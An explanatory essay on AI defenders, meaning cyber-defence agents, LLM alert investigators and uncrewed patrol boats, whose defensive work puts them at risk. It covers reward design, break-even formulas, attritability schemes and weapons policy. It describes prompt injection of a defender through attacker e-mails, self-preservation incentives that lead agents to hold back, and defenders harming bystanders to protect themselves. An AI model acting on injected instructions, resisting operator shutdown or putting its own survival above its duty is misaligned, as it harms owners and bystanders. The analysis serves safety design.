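# Reliability of AI Defenders When Defending Puts Them at Risk

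## What AI defenders do and how defending can harm them

An AI defender is an artificial intelligence system that protects something else, such as a computer network, a military base, a ship or a vehicle. Some defenders are programs that find intruders on a network and remove them. Others are machines that patrol a harbour or a fence. This work brings defenders close to attackers, which puts them at risk. An attacker can compromise a defender by gaining influence over its behaviour, data or credentials. Enemy fire can destroy it, or its owner can switch it off. The people who trained it may also have penalised the action needed to respond to an attack. Designers respond to these risks by building in some self-protection, but a defender with too much of it may not do enough when its owner most depends on it.

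Autonomous cyber defence is the usual term for AI that defends networks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London use it for systems that harden networks, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them without a human assigning each task. Oesch, Austria and colleagues wrote in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) that nobody yet used such agents in practice. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that by September 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was building Cyber Shield, a set of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

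On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models to exploit old, known weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. AI defenders that wait for a human to approve every step will struggle at that pace, which is the main argument for letting some of them act alone.

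### A network agent that learns by trial and error

One of the most popular test beds for these agents is CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in which entrants submit a program to defend a simulated company network. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the network as 13 hosts (individual computers) in three zones separated by firewalls. The attacker starts among the users' machines and has to work inward to reach a critical server. At each step the defending agent picks one of 145 actions, most of them variants of a few basic moves. It can do nothing, inspect a host, plant a decoy service, remove an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access, or restore the host to a known clean state. Restoring evicts any attacker, but it also interrupts whatever the host was doing. Oesch and colleagues note that agents in other simulators can also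 isolate a host from the rest of the network.

The agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) sets out the vocabulary. The *state* is the condition of the network at a given moment, and the agent usually sees only part of it. An *action* is what the agent does next, and its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that the designers have tied to what they want. An *episode* is one complete run of the exercise, and *termination* is the end of that run, after which the agent receives no more reward.

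Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps after time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^{100}$ is about 0.37, so a reward a hundred steps later still matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same factor is about 0.00003, so that reward counts for almost nothing.

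Training takes thousands or even millions of rounds, and the agent would make far too many mistakes for a live network, so it trains in a simulator. It cannot learn about anything the simulator leaves out, and CAGE 2 leaves out most of the danger to the defender. The defender's own host is kept apart from the others, and *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) counts only the other 12 of the 13 hosts as exposed. The episode also runs for a fixed number of steps whatever happens. Attackers therefore cannot hack the agent or shut it down. Its own actions can still lose it points, because restoring a host carries a penalty.

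An agent on a real network has no such protection. It runs on a machine that can be attacked, and it has the rights to cut off or wipe other machines, so an attacker who takes control of it gains those rights. CSET's requirements for a fielded system include security against theft and compromise, as well as the ability of human operators to redirect or terminate it. A defender therefore has to resist attackers who try to switch it off while still allowing its operators to do so.

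### A language model that investigates alerts

A large language model starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that human raters or automatic checks approve. To turn the model into an agent, engineers add software that Johnson calls a harness, which guides the model's actions, manages its memory and determines when a human has to step in. The model writes a request, for instance to search a log. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task is done.

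Suppose an alert shows that an employee's account logged in from two countries within an hour. The agent pulls the sign-in records, reads the employee's recent e-mails and checks the laptop for unfamiliar programs. Then it closes the alert, asks an analyst to lock the account, or locks the account itself. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring how to use frontier models safely in government cyber defence, according to its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

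An AI defender risks being compromised when it reads e-mails and files from an attacker, because any of them may contain instructions aimed at the model. An agent that follows those instructions works for the attacker, with the defender's credentials. It could avoid this risk by never opening suspicious material, but it would then miss many attacks. An intruder with administrator rights can also stop the agent or revoke its access.

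This agent can be penalised by its developers or by its owner. If the developers gave low scores to anything that looked like hacking, the agent may also be discouraged from legitimate work that looks similar, such as taking apart malware. The owner may penalise it for mistakes. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that defensive actions run on the live system, whereas an attack that goes wrong merely fails. In Martin's account of the argument, a patch that takes down the company's remote access, or a firewall rule that breaks a business function, causes the disruption it was supposed to prevent. Defensive work also often has no clear end state that an automated system can use to judge whether it has succeeded. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that nobody should rely on agentic defence yet. The advice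 is to begin with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. That is sensible for now, but it leaves open how an agent will behave once it has permission to act.

### An uncrewed boat that guards a ship

An uncrewed boat guarding a moored warship might circle it, warn any craft that approaches, and steer into the path of one that keeps coming. Blocking the craft exposes the boat to collision or gunfire. Whether the boat should do this depends on what its owner is prepared to lose. Some owners buy attritable craft, which are cheap enough to lose, or expendable ones, which are meant to be used up. Training in simulation can also discourage the boat from blocking if every collision is penalised, because hitting a hostile craft then loses as many points as hitting a pier.

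The boat also has networked computers that an enemy can attack. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), written for a NATO research group, describes a software agent designed to protect such computers on board a vehicle, a vessel or an uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, malware passes from infected service equipment into the vehicle's control system during routine maintenance. Once the mechanics unplug the equipment, the malware probes the on-board network, breaks into the battle management system and tries to hijack the radio. Defending agents on the various subsystems notice the probing, warn one another, refuse changes to the radio's configuration and isolate the affected systems. They may have to do this without help, because the enemy can jam communications and any crew on board has neither the time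 nor the skill to respond.

The defending agent runs on the same computers as the malware it hunts, and Kott and colleagues expect the malware to seek it out and destroy it. They therefore require the agent to be stealthy, resistant to compromise and capable of self-defence. These requirements can conflict with defending the computers. Deleting a malicious program can reveal the agent's presence. Asking another agent for help produces traffic that an enemy can observe, so Kott and colleagues accept that the agent will often have to work alone. This may be the right trade-off, since an agent that is exposed and destroyed early can't protect anything afterwards. But it means the specification calls for some self-protection at the expense of immediate defence, and somebody has to decide how much.

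### Why a penalty differs from destruction

A penalty for restoring a host and the sinking of a boat affect the return in different ways. The penalty is one term in the sum of rewards. The designer chooses its size, and the agent can still collect rewards afterwards. Destruction ends the episode, so the agent loses all the reward it would otherwise have gone on to collect, which is its continuation value. This loss can influence training even if nobody specifies its size.

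If a boat earns 1 point for every step of a patrol with no fixed end, its continuation value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. It loses all 100 by sinking, compared with 5 for touching another vessel if the penalty for that is 5 points. If an engineer lowers $\gamma$ to 0.9, perhaps just to make training more stable, the boat loses only 10 points by sinking, although it is worth as much as before.

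The effect can even reverse. In CAGE 2, the agent loses points at every step for each host on which the attacker has privileged access, and the best possible score is zero. If the agent's destruction could end such an episode early, it would also end the losses. An agent under heavy attack would then score better by being destroyed than by continuing to defend, so training would encourage recklessness.

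Compromise is harder to capture in an agent's return. A hijacked agent keeps running and may keep collecting reward, or signals that look like reward, while it serves someone else. Its return won't reflect the takeover unless the designers simulate takeovers and penalize them.

### Holding back without fear

Holding back means defending less than the system is able to, because defending puts it at risk. A system can hold back without fear or a wish to survive if inaction scored better in training.

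Hicks and colleagues give an example of a typical reward scheme, in which an agent receives −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose the −2 applies at every step on which the attacker holds the host. Waiting then scores −1.9. Restoring scores −1, plus a further −2 if the attacker gets straight back in. If that happens with probability $p$, restoring scores $-1 - 2p$ on average, which beats waiting only when $p$ is below 0.45. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore leaves the host alone if the attacker is more persistent than that. Looking further ahead favours restoring, because a clean host may stay clean for a while, but if the attacker always returns at once, waiting scores better however far ahead the agent looks. The owner may still want the host restored, for example because customer records leak at every step that the attacker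 is inside, which the reward scheme doesn't take into account.

Language models may behave the same way for other reasons, such as an instruction to avoid risky files or patterns learned from human writing. Researchers have reported models that avoid simulated death.

### Four failures that can look alike

An owner who finds a breached server and an idle defender does not yet know whether the defender was *unable* to help or could have helped but *held back*. A defender is unable to help if it misses the attack or has no action that would stop it. The remaining failures involve doing too much. *Recklessness* is taking risks that the owner would not accept, as when the patrol boat rams a craft that a warning would have turned away. A defender can also *harm others to protect itself*, for instance by firing on a fishing boat that drifts too close, or by cutting off a hospital ward's computers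 to keep an intruder away from its own host.

The number of actions a defender takes does not show how well it is defending. Claypoole and colleagues analyzed two leading entries to CAGE 2, including the winner. About 56% of the winner's actions were attempts to remove an attacker, but only 0.26% of its actions were removals on a host where the attacker had the kind of access that a removal can clear. Both entries also restored hosts too readily. In roughly 65–70% of cases, a removal would have worked just as well, without the penalty or interruption of a restore. An agent that was avoiding the penalty would not do that. More likely, the agents could not tell how much access the attacker had, or training never taught them that it mattered. Against a dummy attacker that did nothing, both agents correctly stayed idle at nearly every step and achieved the best possible score.

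A better way to tell whether a defender is unable to defend or is holding back is to repeat the same attack without the risk, either by removing the penalty or by guaranteeing that the defender survives. If it then defends better, it had been holding back. If nothing changes, the problem is more likely a lack of skill, information or tools. The distinction matters because a fix for one problem can worsen another. A heavier penalty for losing the boat may restrain a reckless boat, but it will make an overly cautious one hold back even more.

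## Deciding how much of the defender to risk

Anyone who builds or buys a defender first has to decide how serious its loss would be. Without that estimate, nobody can judge whether the defender is too cautious or too reckless. If a patrol boat stays clear of a speeding craft, a recording of the incident won't show whether the boat was too cautious or was right to preserve itself for a more serious threat.

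### The break-even rule

Suppose the boat can either block the craft or stay clear. Let $V$ be the value of the ship it guards and $L$ the full cost of losing the boat, both in the same points. Blocking raises the ship's chance of surviving from $p_0$ to $p_1$, but it also raises the boat's chance of sinking from $q_0$ to $q_1$. On average, blocking is worth $p_1V - q_1L$ and staying clear is worth $p_0V - q_0L$. Blocking is therefore better when

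$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > (q_1 - q_0)\,L$$

The boat should defend if the increase in the chance of saving the asset, multiplied by the asset's value, is greater than the increase in the chance of losing the defender, multiplied by the full cost of that loss.

Suppose the ship is worth 100 points and the boat's value, $L$, is 20. Blocking raises the ship's chance of surviving from 0.5 to 0.8 and the boat's chance of sinking from 0.1 to 0.6. The expected gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30 points and the expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the boat should block. It should hold back only if $L$ exceeds 30 / 0.5 = 60. The owner doesn't need a precise estimate of $L$, because blocking is the right choice whether the boat is worth 15 points or 45.

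The decision should count only the risk that defending adds. If $L$ is 55, the added risk is an expected loss of 27.5 points, and the boat should still block. An engineer who counts the whole 0.6 chance of sinking gets 33 points and wrongly holds the boat back. The added risk can also be negative, because an intruder that a network agent leaves alone may attack the agent next. If evicting the intruder makes both the server and the agent safer, no value of $L$ justifies holding back.

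The comparison also has to include milder options. Suppose sounding a siren raises the ship's chance of surviving by 0.2 and the boat's chance of sinking by 0.1. At $L = 20$, the siren is worth 20 − 2 = 18 points more than doing nothing and blocking is worth 20 more than doing nothing, so blocking is still best. At $L = 30$, the siren is worth 17 and blocking 15. For any $L$ between 25 and 60, blocking is better than doing nothing but worse than the siren, so a boat that blocks in that range is reckless even though it passes the simple test.

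The rule compares averages, so an owner who especially fears rare disasters will want a stricter one. The rule also assumes that losing the boat is equally bad whether or not the ship survives. This can make holding the boat back look better than it is, because a boat that guards only one ship is of little use once that ship has sunk.

### Expendable, attritable and survivable systems

Armed forces rarely put a number on $L$. Instead, they sort equipment into categories by how readily they would accept its loss. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024), a background report for the US Department of Defense, describes a spectrum from expendable systems, which the owner intends to lose, to crewed aircraft, which the owner always plans to get back. Attritable systems lie in between. The owner does not intend to lose them, but the commander may accept a higher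 rate of loss.

Laurence Thomson, a Chief of the General Staff Fellow, explains a similar British Army scheme in *20:40:40* (Wavell Room, 2026). The numbers are rough percentages of the whole force, and commanders will apply them differently from unit to unit.

| Scheme | To be used up | May be lost | Must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | Expendable: one use, very low cost | Attritable: 1 to 100 uses, $2–20 million | Sophisticated: many uses, high cost |
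| Limits from Congress for drones that fly with crewed aircraft | Expendable: up to $3 million | Attritable: up to $10 million | Exquisite: up to $25 million |
| British Army | Consumable (40%): one-way drones, decoys | Attritable (40%): reusable uncrewed vehicles | Survivable (20%): crewed vehicles, helicopters, infantry |

General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, wanted half of the spending to go to the survivable 20% and half to everything else, according to Fiorenza, in *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation*. That is four times as much money for each percentage point of the force. Thomson justifies the extra protection by replacement time as well as expense, since armoured vehicles and helicopters take longer to build. The uncrewed layers are there to take risks on behalf of the crewed one. Walker has since said that no crewed platform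 should ever deploy without uncrewed ground vehicles, as reported in Forces News' *What is 20-40-40?*

Protecting a machine can be self-defeating. Thomson describes a "survivability paradox", a term from Phillips-Levine and colleagues. An army with few machines concentrates its capabilities in them, so it has reason to make each one harder to destroy. This raises the price, and the army can then afford even fewer. In the break-even rule, armour lowers the added chance of loss but makes each loss larger. If armour halves the patrol boat's added risk from 0.5 to 0.25 but triples $L$ from 20 to 60, the expected loss from blocking rises from 10 points to 15.

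### The dispute over "attritable"

The first official US use of "attritable" was in a 1999 test report on the Predator drone, according to Milonas and colleagues. The testers called the drone attritable because it cost less than $3.5 million and would not compromise sensitive technology if it came down in enemy territory. Later uses of the term often kept the price criterion but dropped the condition about sensitive technology.

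Even the price is unsettled, since machines called attritable differ in price by a factor of 10,000. Milonas and colleagues give the Pentagon's range as $2–20 million, but also describe a drone that starts at about $39,800 as attritable. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo* reports that the US Army used the name "Purpose-Built, Attritable Systems" for a programme of small attack drones and asked companies for models under $2,000.

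Buyers can check a price limit and write it into a contract, and it gives designers a reason to leave out expensive features. James Giordano and John Bitterman of the US National Defense University nevertheless reject it as a definition of "attritable" in Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026). They would call a system attritable if it is designed to complete a mission and return when possible, and if its loss is operationally and economically acceptable because industry can replace it at the pace of combat. A cheap drone would fail that test if it depended on a scarce chip. They also argue that the same machine can be attritable in one campaign and indispensable in another.

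Drones that are cheap individually can also cost a lot in total. At $35,000 each, roughly the price of an attack drone that the United States recently used against Iranian targets, 10,000 drones a month would cost $350 million and 200,000 would cost $7 billion. Giordano and Bitterman take the lower number of drones from the fighting in Ukraine. The higher number is an extrapolation to a long war with a power such as China. Neither total includes storage, transport or software updates.

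Giordano and Bitterman propose replacing price limits with a scale from 1, for systems the owner accepts losing entirely, to 7, for irreplaceable national assets. Assessors would score each system on a dozen criteria, including supply chains, the risk of capture and the effect on the mission. They offer this as a first draft and do not specify how to weight the criteria.

They have the better argument about what a loss means, but their scale doesn't give a value for $L$. A score of 5 ranks a boat above one that scores 4, but it doesn't show how many such boats a ship is worth. At level 5, a loss is also acceptable only if replacements keep up with combat. Whether they do can change during a war, so a label chosen at purchase can't determine what the boat should do on a given night.

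### Whether any of this reaches the software

US policy on losing small drones has changed largely because penalties discouraged soldiers from flying them. The Pentagon used to treat every drone as durable property. A soldier who lost one, even in combat, could face an investigation and a cut in pay. Colonel Nick Ryan, who managed the Army's drone requirements, said some units had become reluctant to fly. Soldiers called one model the "flying FLIPL", after the investigation's initials, and preferred to leave it on a shelf, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape*.

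The penalty could also make soldiers reckless. Ryan said that some might put themselves at risk in combat zones to recover a lost drone and avoid the paperwork. An Army logistics officer estimated in Breaking Defense's *Army to soldiers* (2025) that each investigation took $8,000–9,000 of a sergeant's time. For a $5,000 drone, that nearly triples the cost of the loss. Commanders could often write a drone off instead. A lieutenant colonel could do so if it was worth less than $10,000 and carried nothing sensitive, and a colonel if it was worth less than $250,000, but many believed that an investigation was compulsory. These are a few officials' accounts of human behaviour, but they show how a penalty for losing equipment can discourage its use even when the owner wants it used.

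In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to account for drones under 55 pounds as consumables. His memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025), compares these drones to munitions and warns that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". Ryan expected the order to make soldiers less hesitant.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command still needs legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November 30 planning memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operations. The approved mission includes building "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare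 Command*).

A cost exchange usually compares what each side spends to destroy the other's weapons. A favorable exchange is a reasonable aim for a long war but a poor guide for a single defender, because the comparison leaves out the value of the asset being defended. A $100,000 boat that sinks while stopping a $2,000 drone loses the exchange by fifty to one, but the loss is well worth it if the drone would otherwise have crippled a warship.

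None of these policies gives the software a value of $L$. Hegseth's memo calls for daily data collection and nightly retraining of models, but does not specify how a model should weigh its own loss. The British scheme tells commanders which parts of the force should "endure, be risked or be expended", but leaves engineers to turn those words into numbers.

If the owner doesn't choose a value for $L$, the engineer will end up choosing it. Setting $L$ to zero is close to what the roboticist Ronald Arkin recommends for military robots, but leaving out any penalty for sinking doesn't necessarily do that, because the reward a trained boat forfeits by sinking can still act as a penalty. It would be better for the owner to set $L$ for each mission and revise it as reserves shrink. A boat can follow these revisions without retraining only if its policy takes the current value of $L$ as an input.

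### What a loss costs beyond the purchase price

An enemy that recovers a lost defender can get its sensors, software, AI models and mission data. Giordano and Bitterman warn that the enemy may reverse-engineer the technology or learn how the owner collects intelligence, and that these losses can far exceed the price of the machine. For an AI defender, the trained model may be the most serious loss. An enemy who extracts it can test thousands of attacks against it in simulation, then use the best one on every other boat running the same model, so this part of $L$ grows with the size of the fleet, even if each boat is cheap.

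Owners can limit what an enemy learns from a captured machine by leaving secrets out of it. Researchers at the US Air Force's Air University want attritable systems to use commercial parts, so that losing one gives away little intelligence or technology, according to Milonas and colleagues. Owners can also destroy whatever the enemy might recover, as US forces did with a Reaper drone that had made a forced landing in the Middle East (White 2026, *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*). Fear of capture can persist after the original reason for it has passed. An Army official told Breaking Defense that the reluctance to write off drones probably began in Iraq and Afghanistan, where some strayed into other territory and "were exploited".

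Revealed tactics are a different kind of loss, because the owner may suffer it even if the defender survives. An enemy who watches the boat block one craft learns how close the boat lets others come and which way it turns. Because the act of defending causes this loss, it should be subtracted from the gain, not included in $L$. If blocking reveals tactics worth 5 points, the 30-point gain in the example falls to 25 and the break-even value of $L$ falls from 60 to 50.

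### When a gap in cover justifies holding back

The owner also suffers harm while waiting for a replacement. The 2026 war with Iran shows how large a gap losses can leave. The United States lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of its prewar fleet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*. Reapers cost up to $50 million each, and the Air Force's chief of staff called the Reaper "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war. They are remotely piloted aircraft rather than AI defenders, and communication failures caused some of the losses.

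The Air Force responded to its Reaper losses by speeding up work on a cheaper, more expendable successor, according to *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (Scanlon, 2026). The planned airframe would cost $10 million, with sensors and other systems extra, according to *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (Novelly, 2026).

A defender that is cheap or considered expendable can still take a long time to replace. A PAC-3 MSE interceptor missile can be fired only once, yet it takes at least 31 months to build, according to Defense One. Even with small attack drones, a unit has to consider how many it has left. Colonel Timothy Gatlin of the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division told Breaking Defense that the division thinks of them as a type of ammunition and asks how many each kind of operation will need.

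The patrol boat shows how a gap can change the right decision. Suppose its price and the secrets on board are worth 20 points, and that the harbour holds other ships that it also guards. On any night there is a 1 in 20 chance of a minor intrusion, which the boat can turn away at almost no risk to itself. Without the boat, each intrusion costs the owner 10 points. An unguarded night therefore costs 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average, and if a replacement takes $T$ nights to arrive,

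$$L = 20 + 0.5\,T$$

If a replacement is a week away, $L$ is 23.5 and the boat should block the attack on the 100-point ship. If the wait is 80 nights, $L$ reaches 60, the break-even point. At 120 nights $L$ is 80, so the added risk from blocking is an expected loss of 0.5 × 80 = 40 points, which exceeds the gain of 30. The boat should then stay clear, and a test would be wrong to count this as holding back.

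The same boat can cross that line during a single battle. If the owner starts with ten boats, the other nine can cover for the first one lost, but no boats are left to cover for the last.

Saving the boat makes sense only if it has better work ahead. Suppose that every later attack will be exactly like tonight's, that blocking sinks the boat half the time and staying clear is safe, and that no replacement will ever come. A boat that always blocks will then fight two attacks on average, including the one that sinks it. Each fight is worth 30 points, so saving the boat tonight preserves 60 points of future protection. The boat's price adds nothing to this, because staying clear only postpones the loss. $L$ is exactly 60, or lower if the attacks might stop or a replacement might arrive. Waiting is never better than blocking tonight, and a boat that always waits protects nothing.

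### A defender that can be restored from a copy

Software is much easier to replace than a boat. If an attacker only deletes a network agent, the owner can start a clean copy within minutes, losing a little protection in the meantime and whatever the agent had learned since the last backup. Suppose that loss is worth 2 points, the agent guards a server worth 100, and acting adds 0.5 to the chance of deletion. The expected loss from acting is 1 point, so the agent should act despite the risk of deletion if doing so improves the server's chances by more than one percentage point.

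The agents that Kott and colleagues designed for military vehicles may be unable to fetch a clean copy while an enemy is jamming communications. The same program can therefore have a low $L$ in a data centre and a high $L$ on board a vehicle.

Compromise is a more serious problem, because a fresh copy can't take back stolen data or undo what the attacker did with the agent's credentials. The copy has the same weakness that let the attacker in, and a recent backup may already contain the attacker's changes. The owner also has no reason to restore the agent until somebody notices the takeover.

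The owner should therefore price deletion and compromise separately. Suppose that acting improves the server's chances by 0.3, for a gain of 30 points. It adds 0.5 to the chance of deletion, at a cost of 2 points, and 0.1 to the chance of compromise, at a cost of $C$. The agent should act if

$$30 > 0.5 \times 2 + 0.1 \times C$$

which means that $C$ must be below 290. If the agent can control only this server, a takeover might cost about 100 points and the agent should act. If it has administrator rights over a whole company worth 1,000 points, a takeover could cost all of that, and the agent should hold back unless the added chance of compromise is below about 3%. The owner can often avoid this choice by restricting the agent's rights to the server it is defending, which lowers $C$ without making the agent any more timid.

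## Setting rules for force used to protect the defender

A defender can also reduce its own risk by using force. Suppose the patrol boat carries a gun, and a craft speeds towards it at night. If the boat fires, it may stop an attack, or it may kill a family whose steering has jammed. The break-even rule doesn't cover the decision to fire, because it counts only the owner's potential losses. The owner needs a separate rule for when the boat may use force to save itself, and a plan for when it may not.

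### Arkin's case for holding fire

Ronald Arkin believes that armed robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. One reason is that robots can hold fire while a target is uncertain. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may die by hesitating, and so has a motive to shoot first. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots do not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", and a commander can sacrifice them if necessary.

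A small extension of the break-even rule shows how much difference this could make. Let $p$ be the chance that the craft is hostile, and let $s$ be the amount by which firing lowers the boat's chance of sinking if it is. Let $H$ be the harm done by firing on innocent people. $L$ is still the full cost of losing the boat. If the boat's own survival is the only thing at stake, firing does more good than harm on average when

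$$p\,s\,L > (1-p)\,H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{H}{H + sL}$$

Suppose $H$ is 100 points, as bad as losing the ship, and $s$ is 0.5. Firing to protect an uncrewed boat worth 20 points would require 91% certainty. If the boat had a crew whose lives also counted for 100 points, $L$ would be 120 and the threshold would fall to 62.5%. If $L$ were zero, no level of certainty would justify firing. The law of war doesn't let commanders trade civilians for equipment this freely, so the formula can't serve as a rule of engagement. But it supports Arkin's main point that taking people off the boat removes most of the reason to fire when uncertain.

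Arkin's evidence is mostly about human failings. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and violations were more common among troops who had lost a team member. Arkin also cites the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributes this partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already expect.

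This is good evidence that fear and stress distort human judgement, but it doesn't show that a robot would judge better. A robot that learned from exercises in which every fast craft was hostile could make the same mistake as the Vincennes crew without any stress. Holding fire is useful only if the robot learns something while it waits, and Arkin lists telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. He accepts that it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed.

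Arkin's claim is also only about what designers can build. Training may still teach a boat to protect itself, so the owner has to check that the boat actually has the restraint.

### Why owners still protect their machines

Arkin's argument is weaker when boats are scarce. In the earlier example, a boat that would take 120 nights to replace had an $L$ of 80. Under the formula above, that boat would fire at 71% certainty, which is much closer to the crewed boat's 62.5% than to the cheap boat's 91%. An owner with few boats and slow suppliers therefore has almost as much reason to want a low firing threshold as a frightened crew does.

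A machine that never protects itself may also be easy to remove. Suppose the enemy sends one craft to sink the boat and another, a few minutes later, to attack the ship. Blocking the second craft would be worth 30 points, as before, so losing the boat early subtracts 50 points instead of 20. The required certainty therefore falls from 91% to 80%. An enemy who knows that the boat never fires can also keep sending cheap craft at it until one gets through.

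Both objections are right about the boat's value, but it would still be unwise to let that value affect the decision to shoot. If it did, people in a passing fishing boat would be in more danger whenever the owner's supplier fell behind. It would be better to base the certainty required for lethal force on the harm a mistake would cause, and to use $L$ for the boat's other defensive measures, such as speeding up, turning away, sounding its siren, releasing decoys or calling for help. These need much less certainty because a wrong guess rarely hurts anyone.

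If the boat always retreats from a fast craft, attackers can chase it away from the ship and then attack the ship unopposed. The boat should therefore retreat towards the ship, or at least to a position where it can still block an attack. It should stop retreating once the threat to the ship is serious enough to pass the break-even test.

The owner will lose some boats under this approach. Each time the scarce boat holds fire against a craft that turns out to be hostile, the expected loss is 0.5 × 80 = 40 points. An owner who can't accept that loss should buy more boats, or armour them, before lowering the standard for shooting at people.

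### What the US directive allows

The main US policy on weapons that select their own targets is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempted some defensive weapons that select targets and fire by themselves while a human operator watches and can stop them. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, can both operate this way against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

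The 2012 exemption covered the defence of crewed bases and crewed platforms such as ships. The Department of Defense's revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), extended it to weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided that the targets are equipment ("materiel").

| A supervised autonomous weapon that defends | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed ship, from on board | Exempt, for time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt, on the same condition |
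| A crewed ship, from a separate craft on the same network | Senior approval | Exempt, on the same condition |
| A deployed uncrewed boat | Senior approval | Exempt, without that condition |
| Any of these, by targeting people | Senior approval | Senior approval |

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that a weapon defending a crewed ship qualifies for the exemption only if it is there to intercept an urgent or overwhelming attack, while a weapon defending an uncrewed boat faces no such limit. On this point, the policy is looser about protecting the machine than about protecting the crew, which is the reverse of what Arkin's argument would suggest.

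Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". A robot dog that carries supplies could be attacked, so a developer could give it an autonomous cannon without senior approval. If the robot then wandered near enemy tanks, which Kallenborn noted tend to have people inside, it could open fire, because almost any shot in enemy territory can pass as self-defence. Likewise, limiting the harbour craft to materiel targets stops it from aiming at a swimmer, but not from sinking a fishing vessel with three people aboard.

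A weapon exempt from senior review must still pass ordinary approvals and realistic testing, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The 2023 text also requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator. Scharre reads this as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons with no limits on time or area. The requirement should restrain Kallenborn's wandering robot, although a commander could still set too large an area.

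It is also unclear how much the senior review ever restrained anyone. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or such weapons had received waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant for urgent military need. The 2023 change may therefore matter less because it removed a barrier than because it signaled to developers that arming a robot for its own protection is routine.

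Both versions of the directive exclude autonomous cyber systems, so neither limits what a network agent may do to save itself. Both also exclude unarmed uncrewed vehicles. An unarmed patrol boat that only steers into another craft's path is probably not covered, even though a collision could kill someone.

The directive may change again soon, if it hasn't already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to issue an update and called for a review every year after that. As of early December, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the update, so anyone building an armed defender should check before relying on the 2023 wording.

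According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Those reports could show how often a machine fires to protect itself and how often it is wrong.

### When nobody is aboard

Lawyers disagree about how much force a state may use to protect a machine with nobody aboard. Some argue that a naval drone belongs to the state's armed forces, so an attack on it is an attack on those forces, and they may respond much as they would if a crewed vessel came under fire. Others argue that self-defence exists to protect people, so defending an empty vessel is protecting property, which justifies less force, particularly against human beings.

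The disagreement matters most outside open war. During an armed conflict, forces may attack an enemy warship even if it poses no immediate threat, so the boat's owner can justify firing without claiming self-defence. In peacetime, or when the approaching craft may be civilian, self-defence could be the only justification available.

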